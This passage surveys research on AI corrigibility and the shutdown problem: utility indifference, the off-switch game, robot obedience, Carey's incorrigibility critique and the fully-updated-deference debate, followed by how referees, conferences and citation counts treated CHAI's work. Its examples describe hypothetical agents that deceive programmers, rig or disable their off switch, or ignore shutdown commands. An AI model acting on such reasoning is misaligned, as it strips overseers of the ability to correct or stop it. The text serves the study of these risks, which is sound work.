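The obvious method is to score the agent on its work while the button is unpressed and give it a fixed reward for shutting down once it is pressed. If the agent expects 10 points from its work and only 2 from shutting down, it will sacrifice some of its work to keep the programmers away from the button, perhaps by deceiving them. If shutting down is worth 20, it may do something alarming to make them press the button.

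Soares and colleagues then examined utility indifference, a technique their co-author Stuart Armstrong had developed at Oxford. It adjusts the shutdown reward so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent shuts down when told to and has no incentive to make a press more or less likely. But it also has no incentive to keep the button working. If it is writing software for heavy machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop on command, because the adjustment makes up for whatever it loses in the shutdown case.

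The adjustment also rewards the agent for rigging when the button is pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that simply watching is worth 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, which is worth 10, and the adjustment makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

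The authors also considered an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function, but quickly dismissed the idea. Their example is an agent that must learn what satisfies people and maximise their "internal satisfaction". It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and they expected it to resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The programmers' protests could change its estimate of what satisfies people, but not the rule that only satisfaction counts.

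### Acting, waiting or switching off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) returned to the uncertain agent and set up the problem as a very small CIRL game. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. She can tell whether U is positive or negative, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which earns U, or switch itself off, which earns 0. It can also tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

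A rational human lets the robot act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting therefore earns U in the first case and 0 in the second, which is max(U, 0). For any value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can expect without her input, since it would act if E[U] were positive and otherwise switch itself off. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. In this game, the information is whether she presses the switch.

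Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to reorganise its owner's kitchen, and estimates that the value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Acting at once is worth the average, 10. If the robot waits for her decision, there is a 60 per cent chance that she will approve, and the plans she approves are worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Leaving her the off switch is therefore worth 8 points more than acting at once, even though the robot already expects her to like the plan.

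This works only because her decision depends on U. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would be worth half of 10, and the robot would do better to disconnect the switch. The paper traces the MIRI result to this difference. If the button press is modeled as a random event, the robot can at best be indifferent to the button, but it has a reason to keep the button if it treats a press as evidence from someone better informed.

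### How rational the human has to be

People make mistakes, so suppose that the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e. When she does, the robot carries out the bad plans and abandons the good ones, which is worth −8 on average. Waiting is then worth

18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

This falls below 10 when e exceeds 8/26, or about 31 per cent. A robot that estimates its owner's error rate to be higher than that will act without asking.

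The margin shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident in its plan. If it believes that U lies between −10 and 90, acting is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5, so a human error rate of just over 1 per cent is enough to make the robot bypass her. A robot that is certain of U will wait only for a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

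A constant error rate is a simplification. In the paper, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, and lets the robot act with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less rational human. With β = 10, the kitchen owner would be wrong about 14 per cent of the time, but mostly about plans that hardly matter to her. Waiting would be worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 if she made the same share of errors at random.

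If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it prefers to wait when

σ² E[π′(U)] > |μ| Pr(C)

where π′ measures how strongly her decision responds to U and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and a responsive human favour waiting, and a strong prior opinion counts against it. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, later extended the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

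"The Off-Switch Game" showed that a robot that exaggerates its uncertainty is easier to switch off but less useful, because it makes poorer choices about when to act and when to ask. This loss of usefulness grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from, so the researchers expected oversight to become harder to encourage as an AI system's decisions become more complex.

IJCAI published the final version, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), in its main track. The paper's introduction quotes Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion of "turning off the power at strategic moments", and every section is about a machine that resists shutdown. The keywords still classify the paper under cooperative games and multi-agent systems.

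"Corrigibility" lists five conditions. The game covers the two about tampering with the button and, when the robot waits, the one about obeying it. The requirement that anything the machine creates also obey the button doesn't arise, because the game ends after one decision. The game also leaves out manipulation, which "Corrigibility" treats as a central danger, because the robot can bypass the human but can't mislead her about its plan.

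### When disobedience pays

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) asks what happens when the robot has to learn what the human wants from her orders. At each step she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or takes a different action that it estimates she would prefer. The paper measures obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order, and "autonomy advantage" as the extra reward the robot earns compared with one that always obeys.

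They proved that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she is not, the robot can use her earlier orders to detect her mistakes, so a blindly obedient robot gives up some reward. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot gained more from its independence and obeyed less over time, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. It eventually gained more with less rational humans, but took longer to learn from them.

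These results assumed that the robot knew which features of the world the human might care about. When Milli and colleagues removed some of those features from its model, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient and did no lasting harm. They concluded that designers should err on the side of a more complex model, and warned that the autonomy advantage could become "rebellion regret".

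They also proposed a safeguard for one type of robot in their study, which picks the preferences that make the human's orders most likely. This robot will follow her first order if any preferences in its model could explain it. The designer can therefore have it obey for a trial period and check how many of the orders its model could explain individually. If it can't explain many of them, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. With a trial of ten orders, the robot did better with this check than without it when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. As in the CIRL experiments, a program played the human.

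CHAI's own research had already weakened the guarantee. A robot with an incomplete model of what people value may override them while calculating that it is helping.

### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) focused his criticism on the same weakness. MIRI funded the work, but he used CHAI's notation and a modified version of the model from "Should Robots be Obedient?". In his main example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the human knows θ. There is a one-in-ten chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, but the robot assigns zero probability to this error.

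The faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. It prefers that action in either case, so nothing the human does to reveal θ can change its choice. When θ is 1, the action is actually worth −50. That combination occurs 5 per cent of the time and lowers the average payoff by 2.5 points, while the other 95 per cent of cases can add at most 1.9, so no strategy the human adopts makes the robot worth using.

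Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty robot treats the command as more evidence about θ, calculates that the risky action is still better than stopping, and carries on. It is as uncertain as the robot in the off-switch game, but about the wrong thing, even though it updates its beliefs correctly given its own model.

Carey then hard-wired the robot to obey the shutdown command. The human can now ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works, the faulty version will do so. Giving the robot a large reward for stopping makes the healthy version stop as well. Utility indifference works only if avoiding the button leaves the robot worse off, and it fails if the robot gains even slightly, for example by reusing the button's parts.

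He also found a case in which the trial period proposed by Milli and colleagues fails. Suppose the robot's software records two different orders as the same one. The robot will predict its owner's orders perfectly throughout the trial and pass, then perform the wrong action indefinitely. If one of the two orders is to shut down, she can't switch the robot off.

Carey argued that people need a shutdown button most when everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the design being right. He proposed a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would still work if they had made large errors elsewhere. He thought the CIRL framework could describe such a system, so his proposal would add to CHAI's approach rather than replace it.

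The mathematics is hard to dispute, but Carey chose the errors in his examples, so they prove that the guarantee can fail but not how often it would. People at CHAI accepted the point. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions that Critch co-wrote while at the centre, cites Carey as showing that a system can still be incorrigible if its designers specify its uncertainty about the reward badly.

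### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection, which he called the "problem of fully updated deference" in an online article, concerns what happens after the robot has finished learning. An uncertain machine lets people switch it off because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it might do better by resisting shutdown, learning everything it can from them, and then pursuing the goal itself, and if it foresees this, it has a reason to resist now.

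The kitchen robot shows how the incentive arises. If its owner errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 18 − 2.6 = 15.4. If the robot could instead disconnect its switch and watch her until it knew U exactly before deciding, that would be worth 18 minus the value lost by watching. The robot would prefer this if that loss were less than 2.6. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges in its final paragraph that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. It calls this an important limitation and says that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn, and then choose.

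If the robot learns U, it will do what its owner would have wanted. The danger is that it learns all it can and is still wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates this with an AI whose designers tried to make it serve human preferences and partly failed. The AI's goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but it doesn't know which colour that is. When they try to shut it down, it asks them for the colour, and once they say red, it no longer needs them.

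Alexander hoped to start a debate between the two camps, and he published a short one. Russell thought the objection misunderstood CHAI's proposal. The AI it described would need a prior that gave zero probability to every goal except coloured paperclips, which no sensible designer would choose. He also argued that "keep observing" is an action the robot can propose to the human. Unless the robot is certain how she will respond, it does better to let her decide, and if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about. Even a robot with a slightly wrong goal might be acceptable. If pursuing that goal gives people 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than on their own.

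Yudkowsky replied that the AI can stop listening before it is certain, once it expects the drawbacks of gathering more evidence to outweigh the benefits. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expected that average to be very far from human values for any learning rule that anyone currently knows how to write down. If someone did find a rule that worked, people would never need to stop the resulting AI, but it still wouldn't let them stop it.

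Alexander did not side with either Russell or Yudkowsky. He thought Russell's argument works unless the AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want, in which case Yudkowsky's does. This seems right, and it makes the disagreement narrower than it looks. Russell and Yudkowsky both accept that a machine with a fixed, known goal will resist shutdown. They differ on how likely a real learning system is to settle on a bad goal, which the off-switch theorem doesn't address because it assumes a sound prior.

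Russell's 99.9 per cent reply also assumes that small errors in the goal cause small losses. The simulations by Milli and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because the robot could do worse than a blindly obedient one when its model was missing features. But those were small artificial problems, and neither Russell nor Yudkowsky offered evidence about existing systems. Alexander also relayed a more practical worry from MIRI, that nobody knew how to build this kind of uncertainty into a system trained by deep learning. Russell answered that future AI might combine deep learning with more programmable methods.

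### A human who knows less than the robot

All these objections assume that the human knows at least as much as the robot about whether the robot's plan is good, which is a strange assumption to make about very capable machines. Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped it in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). All six authors, including Russell, listed CHAI as their affiliation.

The main example is an assistant that helps a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is written for the old version or the new one, but the user doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

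| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns an average of 1 point. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which earns an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 points. In this best plan, the assistant bypasses her half the time, even though it shares her goals and she makes no mistakes.

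The original theorem still holds as a special case. Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. It can also always defer if it can tell her everything it has seen. In the file example, she would then run the code only when it matched her computer, for an average of 2 points.

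The results between these extremes are less intuitive. The assistant can defer less when the human has more information, when the assistant has less, or when the two can exchange a limited message. A designer who tells the human a little more to improve oversight could therefore weaken it. The model keeps several of the original simplifications, including a rational human, a single decision and free human feedback. Garber and colleagues note that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the original result depends on feedback being free.

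The problem also occurs in reverse, because people's behaviour doesn't always reveal what they know. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes an "inference ceiling" for robots that interpret a person's actions as though she were working alone. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to two goals she might have. Under the first goal, only one action is best, and under the second, that action and one other are tied for best. If she takes the action that is best under both goals, the probability the robot assigns to the first goal rises to two-thirds at most, however rational it assumes she is.

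### What the formal version was good for

CHAI gained from stating the shutdown problem as a game, because later authors could name the assumption they were dropping. Soares and colleagues had rejected uncertainty about goals as a solution with one informal example, which readers could only find persuasive or not. Carey restated the same worry with a probability of error, a loss, and a condition under which a hard-wired button helps. Garber and colleagues could change who knows what, keep the rest of the model, and prove when the AI still defers.

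A proof can make a problem look closer to solved than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an appropriate level of uncertainty "leads to safer designs", but left the problem of wrong models of the human to future work. A reader who remembered only the theorem would have missed the case that worried MIRI most, in which the designers have made a mistake that the machine can't recognise. The game also relies on CIRL's assumption that someone can build a robot whose only aim is to serve the human.

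The objections fall only roughly into reviewed papers and forum posts. Yudkowsky's circulated online, and Russell answered it on a blog, but the IJCAI paper already contained a one-sentence concession that other sources of information could give the robot a reason to disable its switch. Two of the other responses were formal papers with ties to MIRI. The institute funded Carey, and the analysis by Wängberg and colleagues grew out of a workshop in its MIRIx programme. A precise model evidently gave MIRI's circle something they could answer with formal work of their own. The conference may have had little to do with this, however, since Wängberg and colleagues cited the 2016 public copy of the off-switch paper, which they could have read even if IJCAI had rejected it.

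## What referees and conference programmes recorded

NIPS publishes the referees' reports on the papers it accepts, including the CIRL and IRD papers. The seven reports on these two papers are mostly about definitions, proofs and experiments. One mentions value alignment, and none mentions the possibility of a catastrophe.

### Four reports on CIRL

Four anonymous referees reviewed the CIRL paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and all four said they had read the whole paper and understood it reasonably well. They liked the model more than the theorems. The second referee praised "this general unifying framework" but had a "quite mixed" opinion because the theoretical results seemed straightforward and some of the proofs "a bit hand wavy". The third thought the model was new and might have practical impact, but did not find the theory "particularly deep". The first also found the work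 novel but, without an experiment on real data, wasn't convinced that it would be useful.

The fourth referee doubted both the novelty and the technical quality, and thought the proof of the first theorem, which turns the two players into a single planner, was "either wrong or not clear enough". In the proof, the robot could simulate the imaginary coordinator, even though the coordinator's actions include giving the human a rule to follow. The referee also called the proof of the third theorem mathematically unsound. Both results seem to have held up. Malik and colleagues built on the first at ICML two years later, and anyone can check the paperclip example behind the third by arithmetic.

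The first referee asked whether the human in the paperclip example departs from expert behaviour only because she makes two items while the robot makes 90 or 100. That is the only reason in the example. If the robot had the same three options as the human, someone with θ above 0.5 would want both to make two paperclips, and an expert demonstration would get her that. The grid experiment doesn't have this weakness, since both players move the same robot, but the second referee wondered whether teaching had done better there only because the human gave a single demonstration.

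The abstract presents CIRL as a formal definition of the value alignment problem. None of the referees used the phrase or considered whether the definition was good. They described it as a paper about learning from demonstrations or cooperation between a human and a robot. The third referee came nearest to the wider argument, asking for an explanation of the King Midas analogy, "since not all readers might be familiar".

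### Three reports on inverse reward design

"Inverse Reward Design", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, got a warmer response than "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" had a year earlier. The first referee wrote that it offered "useful new perspectives on the value alignment problem", found the formulation elegant, and recommended acceptance. The paper uses the term "value alignment" only in passing, so this referee probably already knew of the problem and thought it worth solving. Even so, the referee asked for a test on a realistic task with a reward that came from a person, as the earlier paper's referees had.

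The second referee considered the topic "highly relevant" to the NIPS audience but feared that there was "substantial confusion here at the core idea". The doubt concerned the term Z(w), which adds up the proxies that Alice could have written. The referee expected a sum over the possible *true* rewards instead, because Bayes' rule normally involves dividing by one. The authors could omit that sum because it is the same for every candidate w, but they had to keep Z(w), which varies with w. After reading their reply, the referee understood section 4 "much better" and changed the score, presumably upwards.

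The same referee asked what to do about the robot's prior, but didn't expect a universal answer. This was one of many technical queries in the referee's report, but Russell and Yudkowsky argued about the prior five years later, when they disagreed over whether an uncertain machine would end up with the right goal.

In 2017, even a sympathetic reader might not know the vocabulary of AI safety. The third referee found the problem interesting and relevant to the real world, but asked for a definition of "reward hacking" and couldn't see why the reward in the paper's racing illustration would fail. The referee suggested drawing a race track on which the agent earns a high reward for cutting corners or driving over people.

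NIPS seems to have accepted CIRL as research on how robots learn from people. The evidence for IRD is more mixed, since one of its three referees plainly read it as alignment research. Referees have to judge the technical contribution, so those who didn't mention AI risk weren't necessarily dismissing it, and none of the seven objected to the authors' motives. But Hadfield-Menell had left out the more speculative idea that he thought would not get through peer review, so the referees can't have been reacting to it.

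CHAI's preference for general frameworks continued to cause difficulty with referees. In 2020 Hong Jun Jeon, Milli and Dragan submitted *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, which treats many kinds of human feedback as approximately rational choices. According to NeurIPS's meta-review (2020), referees initially worried that the work was "more of a literature review" than a new contribution. They changed their minds after the authors' response, and in one of the individual reports published by NeurIPS (2020), a referee recommends acceptance because of new experiments and analyses.

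### A rejection and what it changed

These reports cover only accepted papers, so they can't show how often or why referees rejected alignment papers. CHAI's own records have the same gap. Russell lists *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* among the centre's CIRL papers, with the venue HRI 2019, a conference on human-robot interaction, but doesn't mention that a larger conference had already rejected an earlier version. Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, described the rejection in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*.

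Chan began the project as a CHAI intern in 2017. CIRL assumes that the human knows her own reward function, but a person who has never eaten durian can't know whether she likes it. Chan and Hadfield-Menell wanted a model in which she learns what she likes by trying things. This makes the robot's problem much harder, because the robot has to infer what she believes as well as what she likes. Chan trained a neural network to act as the robot, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

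Chan lists three main concerns from ICML's referees, none of them about safety. The framework was very general, but most of the experiments used one simple setting. The referees couldn't see what a reader should conclude from it, and asked whether there were any theorems. Many also misunderstood the method and thought that PPO controlled the human. Chan admits that the paper was rushed, with much of it written in the last two or three days.

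(His follow-up post, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, refers to referees from ICLR 2018 instead. ICML is more likely, because he dates the submission to January 2018 and the rejection to April, by which time ICLR had already chosen its papers.)

Chan and his co-authors then reduced the project to its simplest setting, the multi-armed bandit, which is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The human suggests a machine, the robot plays that one or another, and the human sees the result. They changed the title, added theorems, missed the deadline for ICLR 2019 and sent the paper to HRI, which accepted it with "decent (but not stellar)" reviews.

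The most important theorem in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) is that a robot can do lasting harm by ignoring that people are still learning what they like. If it treats a person's early suggestions as settled preferences and keeps following them, the person may never try the option they would have liked best. Across 100,000 simulated runs, a robot with the right model of the human improved the results of most kinds of learner, while one that assumed the human already knew what they wanted could be worse than no help.

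In his thesis on the earlier version, *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Chan described his model as an extension of CIRL. The published revision doesn't mention CIRL. Chan considers the omission a serious fault and blames an overreaction to the referees. He also describes some of the theorems as "proof of work", included so that readers would take the main point seriously. He remains ambivalent about the new framing, which got the paper published but removed most of what had made the original model interesting.

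The referees improved the paper in one respect by demanding theorems, which led to the result Chan now considers the main one. But CHAI was publishing at these conferences to spread its new model, and this paper lost the model's name in the effort to satisfy the referees.

A single rejection is weak evidence of hostility, because these conferences reject most submissions. ICLR accepted 860 of 3,014 submissions in 2021, or 28.5 per cent, according to Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*. Determining whether referees treated alignment papers differently would also require CHAI's acceptance rate, including the papers it submitted but never published.

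### From a conjecture to a theorem

Peer review affected Critch's result about cooperating programs in another way. The result concerns two programs playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each program can read the other's source code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. This looks circular, since neither seems able to finish its proof before the other does.

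A theorem by the logician Martin Löb avoids the problem. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. Löb's theorem then implies that P has a proof, so both programs cooperate.

The argument assumes that the programs can search forever. A real program has to stop at some point, perhaps after checking every proof of up to a million characters, and Löb's theorem doesn't limit how long the proof will be. If the shortest proof is longer than the limit, both programs stop searching and betray each other. Critch proved a version of the theorem that tracks proof length, and used it to show that the programs will cooperate if their limits are high enough.

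The main difference between MIRI's conjecture and the published theorem was therefore the standard of proof. Russell doesn't mention any other CHAI researcher working on the proof or any correction by the referees, so Critch may simply have finished the work he began at MIRI after moving to a job where journal articles counted for more. The case also shows that at least some of MIRI's mathematical work could pass academic review without anyone turning it into a machine learning paper.

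### Workshops, keynotes and a mistaken date

CHAI's researchers submitted papers to conferences and also helped to decide what appeared at them. Hadfield-Menell organised workshops called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at NIPS 2016 and ICML 2017. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) picked out six papers relevant to long-term safety from a conference of almost 6,000 people. CIRL was one of only two in the main programme, and three of the others were at Hadfield-Menell's workshop. Most of the six were related to IRL, and Krakovna hoped for more variety the following year.

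Hadfield-Menell also organised a workshop called Aligned AI. Russell dates it to NeurIPS 2018, but the Future of Life Institute described its talks in a report on NIPS 2017. The 2017 date is almost certainly right, because an attendee wrote that report, whereas Russell's date comes from a list he and his staff compiled in 2020.

The workshop, which had "aligned" in its name, gave mainstream researchers a place to criticise CHAI's approach. Ian Goodfellow, a leading deep learning researcher, spoke about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. He argued that an agent's uncertainty about human preferences is not enough to make it safe, because such inputs can make it extremely confident in a wrong answer. This was close to Carey's objection that a machine may be sure of the wrong thing, but Goodfellow had made his reputation outside alignment research. He discussed the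 problem publicly because of the workshop.

At the same conference, Abbeel ended his keynote by asking how people could make sure that AI systems shared their values, because "at some point, they might be smarter than us". This was more direct than anything in the IRD paper, which he had co-written, but a keynote speaker doesn't have to convince referees. Abbeel was already famous for robot learning, so NIPS had good reason to invite him whatever he thought about alignment.

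The Future of Life Institute listed four value alignment papers from NIPS 2017, including two from outside CHAI. In one, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human comparisons of the agents' behaviour. In the other, El Mahdi El Mhamdi of the Swiss university EPFL and his colleagues extended the problem of safe interruption to groups of agents. CHAI was therefore one of several groups bringing alignment into the main programme, and some of this would have happened without it.

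Robotics conferences were receptive too. Russell reports that "Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment", on how a robot should interpret a person who is trying to teach it, took second place for a Blue Sky Ideas award at a robotics symposium in 2017. The title named value alignment, so the judges almost certainly knew that was the subject.

### From workshop to main programme

Russell lists CHAI's "The Off-Switch Game" under IJCAI 2017, but the link beside the entry leads to an earlier version of the paper, presented at an AAAI workshop that year. MIRI's paper on shutdown, "Corrigibility", had also appeared at an AAAI workshop, but only CHAI's paper went on to a main conference programme.

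Several other CHAI papers took a similar route:

| Paper | First outing | Final venue |
|---|---|---|
| The Off-Switch Game | AAAI 2017 workshop | IJCAI 2017 |
| Should Robots be Obedient? | NIPS 2016 workshop, apparently as "Should Robots Have Off Switches?" | IJCAI 2017 |
| The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit | Rejected by ICML 2018 | HRI 2019 |
| Preferences Implicit in the State of the World | NeurIPS 2018 workshop | ICLR 2019 |

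Workshops could also reward work that was mainly explanatory. "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning", by Shah and nine colleagues, argued that a robot should learn what someone wants while helping them, instead of learning first and acting afterwards. If Alice is at the office and the robot doesn't know which pie she wants, it can make the crust now and ask about the filling when she gets home. Shah told TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast, that the models weren't new and that he had wanted to explain why he liked them.

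The paper won one of four best-paper awards at a NeurIPS 2020 workshop on cooperation. The audience was friendly, since at least five of the 26 workshop papers the organisers listed had CHAI authors. Adam Gleave, a CHAI student, also helped with the reviewing, although the referees didn't know whose papers they were reading.

Assistance games still appear in main conference programmes. At ICML in 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues presented what they call the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. Their co-authors include Russell and Michael Jordan, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning. The paper's main contribution is theoretical, whereas CIRL's referees had found that paper's theory rather thin.

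A paper could be accepted at a conference without interesting the people there. Shah presented a poster on "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" at a deep reinforcement learning workshop at NeurIPS 2018. It explained how a robot could infer from a tidy dining room that its owner doesn't want the vases broken. ICLR accepted the paper for its main programme, but the host of TalkRL, who had seen the poster, told Shah years later that he hadn't understood why it mattered. Shah thought this reaction was fairly common. Researchers in the field would agree that the work was competent and then ask "so what", because it didn't address the problems they were working on. He thought they should work on alignment, but accepted that they were probably right about what interested them.

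## What citation counts show

Shah suspected that mainstream researchers respected CHAI's papers but saw no use for them. If so, they would rarely have cited the papers, so citations should test CHAI's strategy better than acceptances do. But a paper's citation count also depends on its age, authors and topic, and on how the index counts citations.

### Seven papers and where they appeared

Three CHAI papers and "Corrigibility" are easier to judge alongside three well-known papers from other groups. These are "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (NIPS 2017) and "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019). "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human comparisons, a method now called RLHF. "Risks from Learned Optimization", by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, argues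 that training could produce a model whose own goal differs from the one its designers trained it on. Hubinger and his co-authors released it in instalments on the Alignment Forum and as a paper on arXiv, a public repository that doesn't require peer review.

| Paper | Origin | First public version | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | MIRI and Oxford | 2014 | AAAI workshop, 2015 |
| Concrete Problems in AI Safety | Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley | 2016 | None |
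| Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning | Berkeley (CHAI's founders) | 2016 | NIPS 2016 |
| The Off-Switch Game | CHAI | 2016 | AAAI workshop and IJCAI, 2017 |
| Inverse Reward Design | CHAI | 2017 | NIPS 2017 |
| Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences | OpenAI and DeepMind | 2017 | NIPS 2017 |
| Risks from Learned Optimization | Authors with ties to MIRI | 2019 | None |

Google Scholar lists a citation total for each of these, but comparing two totals reveals little about the effect of venue unless the papers are otherwise alike. "Concrete Problems" and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" each have thousands of citations, although only the second was published at a conference. Much of the second paper's total came about because companies later used its method to train chatbots, which publication at NIPS could hardly have caused. "Concrete Problems" is a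 list of open problems, and authors often cite such a list to explain why their own topic matters. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with turning philosophical worries about AI into a technical agenda.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" is the better test of forum-linked work because it did not appear at a main conference or carry the name of a large company. It introduced the distinction between outer alignment (giving the training process the right objective) and inner alignment (getting a model that actually pursues that objective). Six years later, Roytburg and Miller used the same distinction to summarise alignment research in a study of papers at mainstream conferences. An idea could evidently enter academic vocabulary from the Alignment Forum without peer review. But it was also a conventional paper with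 a full bibliography, so it is not evidence that a forum post alone would have done as well.

"The Off-Switch Game" and "Corrigibility" are the closest pair in subject, but even their citation counts are hard to compare. "Corrigibility", by Soares and colleagues, appeared about two years earlier. It also introduced the word "corrigibility" to the field, and people who use the word tend to cite the paper even when they need nothing else from it. "The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, offered a theorem, which is cited mainly by people who want to extend or dispute it. A higher total for "Corrigibility" could therefore be due to its age or vocabulary, while a higher total for "The Off-Switch Game" could be due to its result or Russell's fame. The two totals alone can't show how much publishing at IJCAI contributed.

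Citations are also harder to count when a paper has several versions. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists the workshop version of the off-switch paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues as a separate publication, and a public copy was already available in 2016. Counting the versions separately will understate how many people cited the work, but merging them will credit the IJCAI paper even when someone cited the public copy, as Wängberg and colleagues did.

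### Who cites CIRL

The citation total for CIRL would be more informative if we knew who cited it. A thousand citations from roboticists would suggest that CHAI had reached the mainstream, while the same number from alignment researchers might only show that alignment had grown. NIPS listed the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues under preference learning, game theory and active learning, so researchers in any of those areas could have found it without being interested in AI risk.

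Several of the papers that built directly on the model nonetheless came from people who already worked on alignment. Malik and colleagues included three of CIRL's original authors, MIRI funded Carey, and Russell co-wrote the 2026 ICML paper on learning algorithms. These papers rely heavily on the model and are not a random sample, and a typical paper that cites CIRL probably uses it much less. A robotics paper that mentions CIRL once in a list of related methods adds as much to the citation count as Carey's detailed critique.

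Counts can also miss influence, as with Chan's bandit paper, which grew out of CIRL but doesn't mention it.

A better method is to look at which papers cite one another. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, did this in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, using a map of the scientific literature to search for clusters of papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Reward learning is the closest of the three to CIRL. The same method could show whether the papers linked to CIRL by citations are mostly about robots, reinforcement learning or alignment. CSET's choice of areas at least indicates that reward learning had become a recognised part of AI safety, though OpenAI and DeepMind also worked on it.

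### The literature that the indexes miss

Forum posts have low citation counts partly because Google Scholar doesn't collect citations for them. Riedel and Deibel's 2020 *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* catalogued research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. It held 358 items from the web, of which 161 were posts on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. It had citation counts for nearly all the papers but not for these posts. Riedel and Deibel thought that comments and upvotes might be a substitute.

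*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected 707 alignment papers from arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. A citation index that ignored the posts would miss three-quarters of these items, although a post is usually a much smaller piece of work than a paper.

Kirchner and colleagues then used a language model to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects had similar numbers, and sorted them into five groups. Theoretical research tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied research on arXiv. There was no sharp boundary between the two, but the most prolific authors were different:

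| Group | Mostly published on | Most prolific authors (number of items) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | arXiv | Sergey Levine (55), Pieter Abbeel (34), Anca Dragan (29), Stuart Russell (23) |
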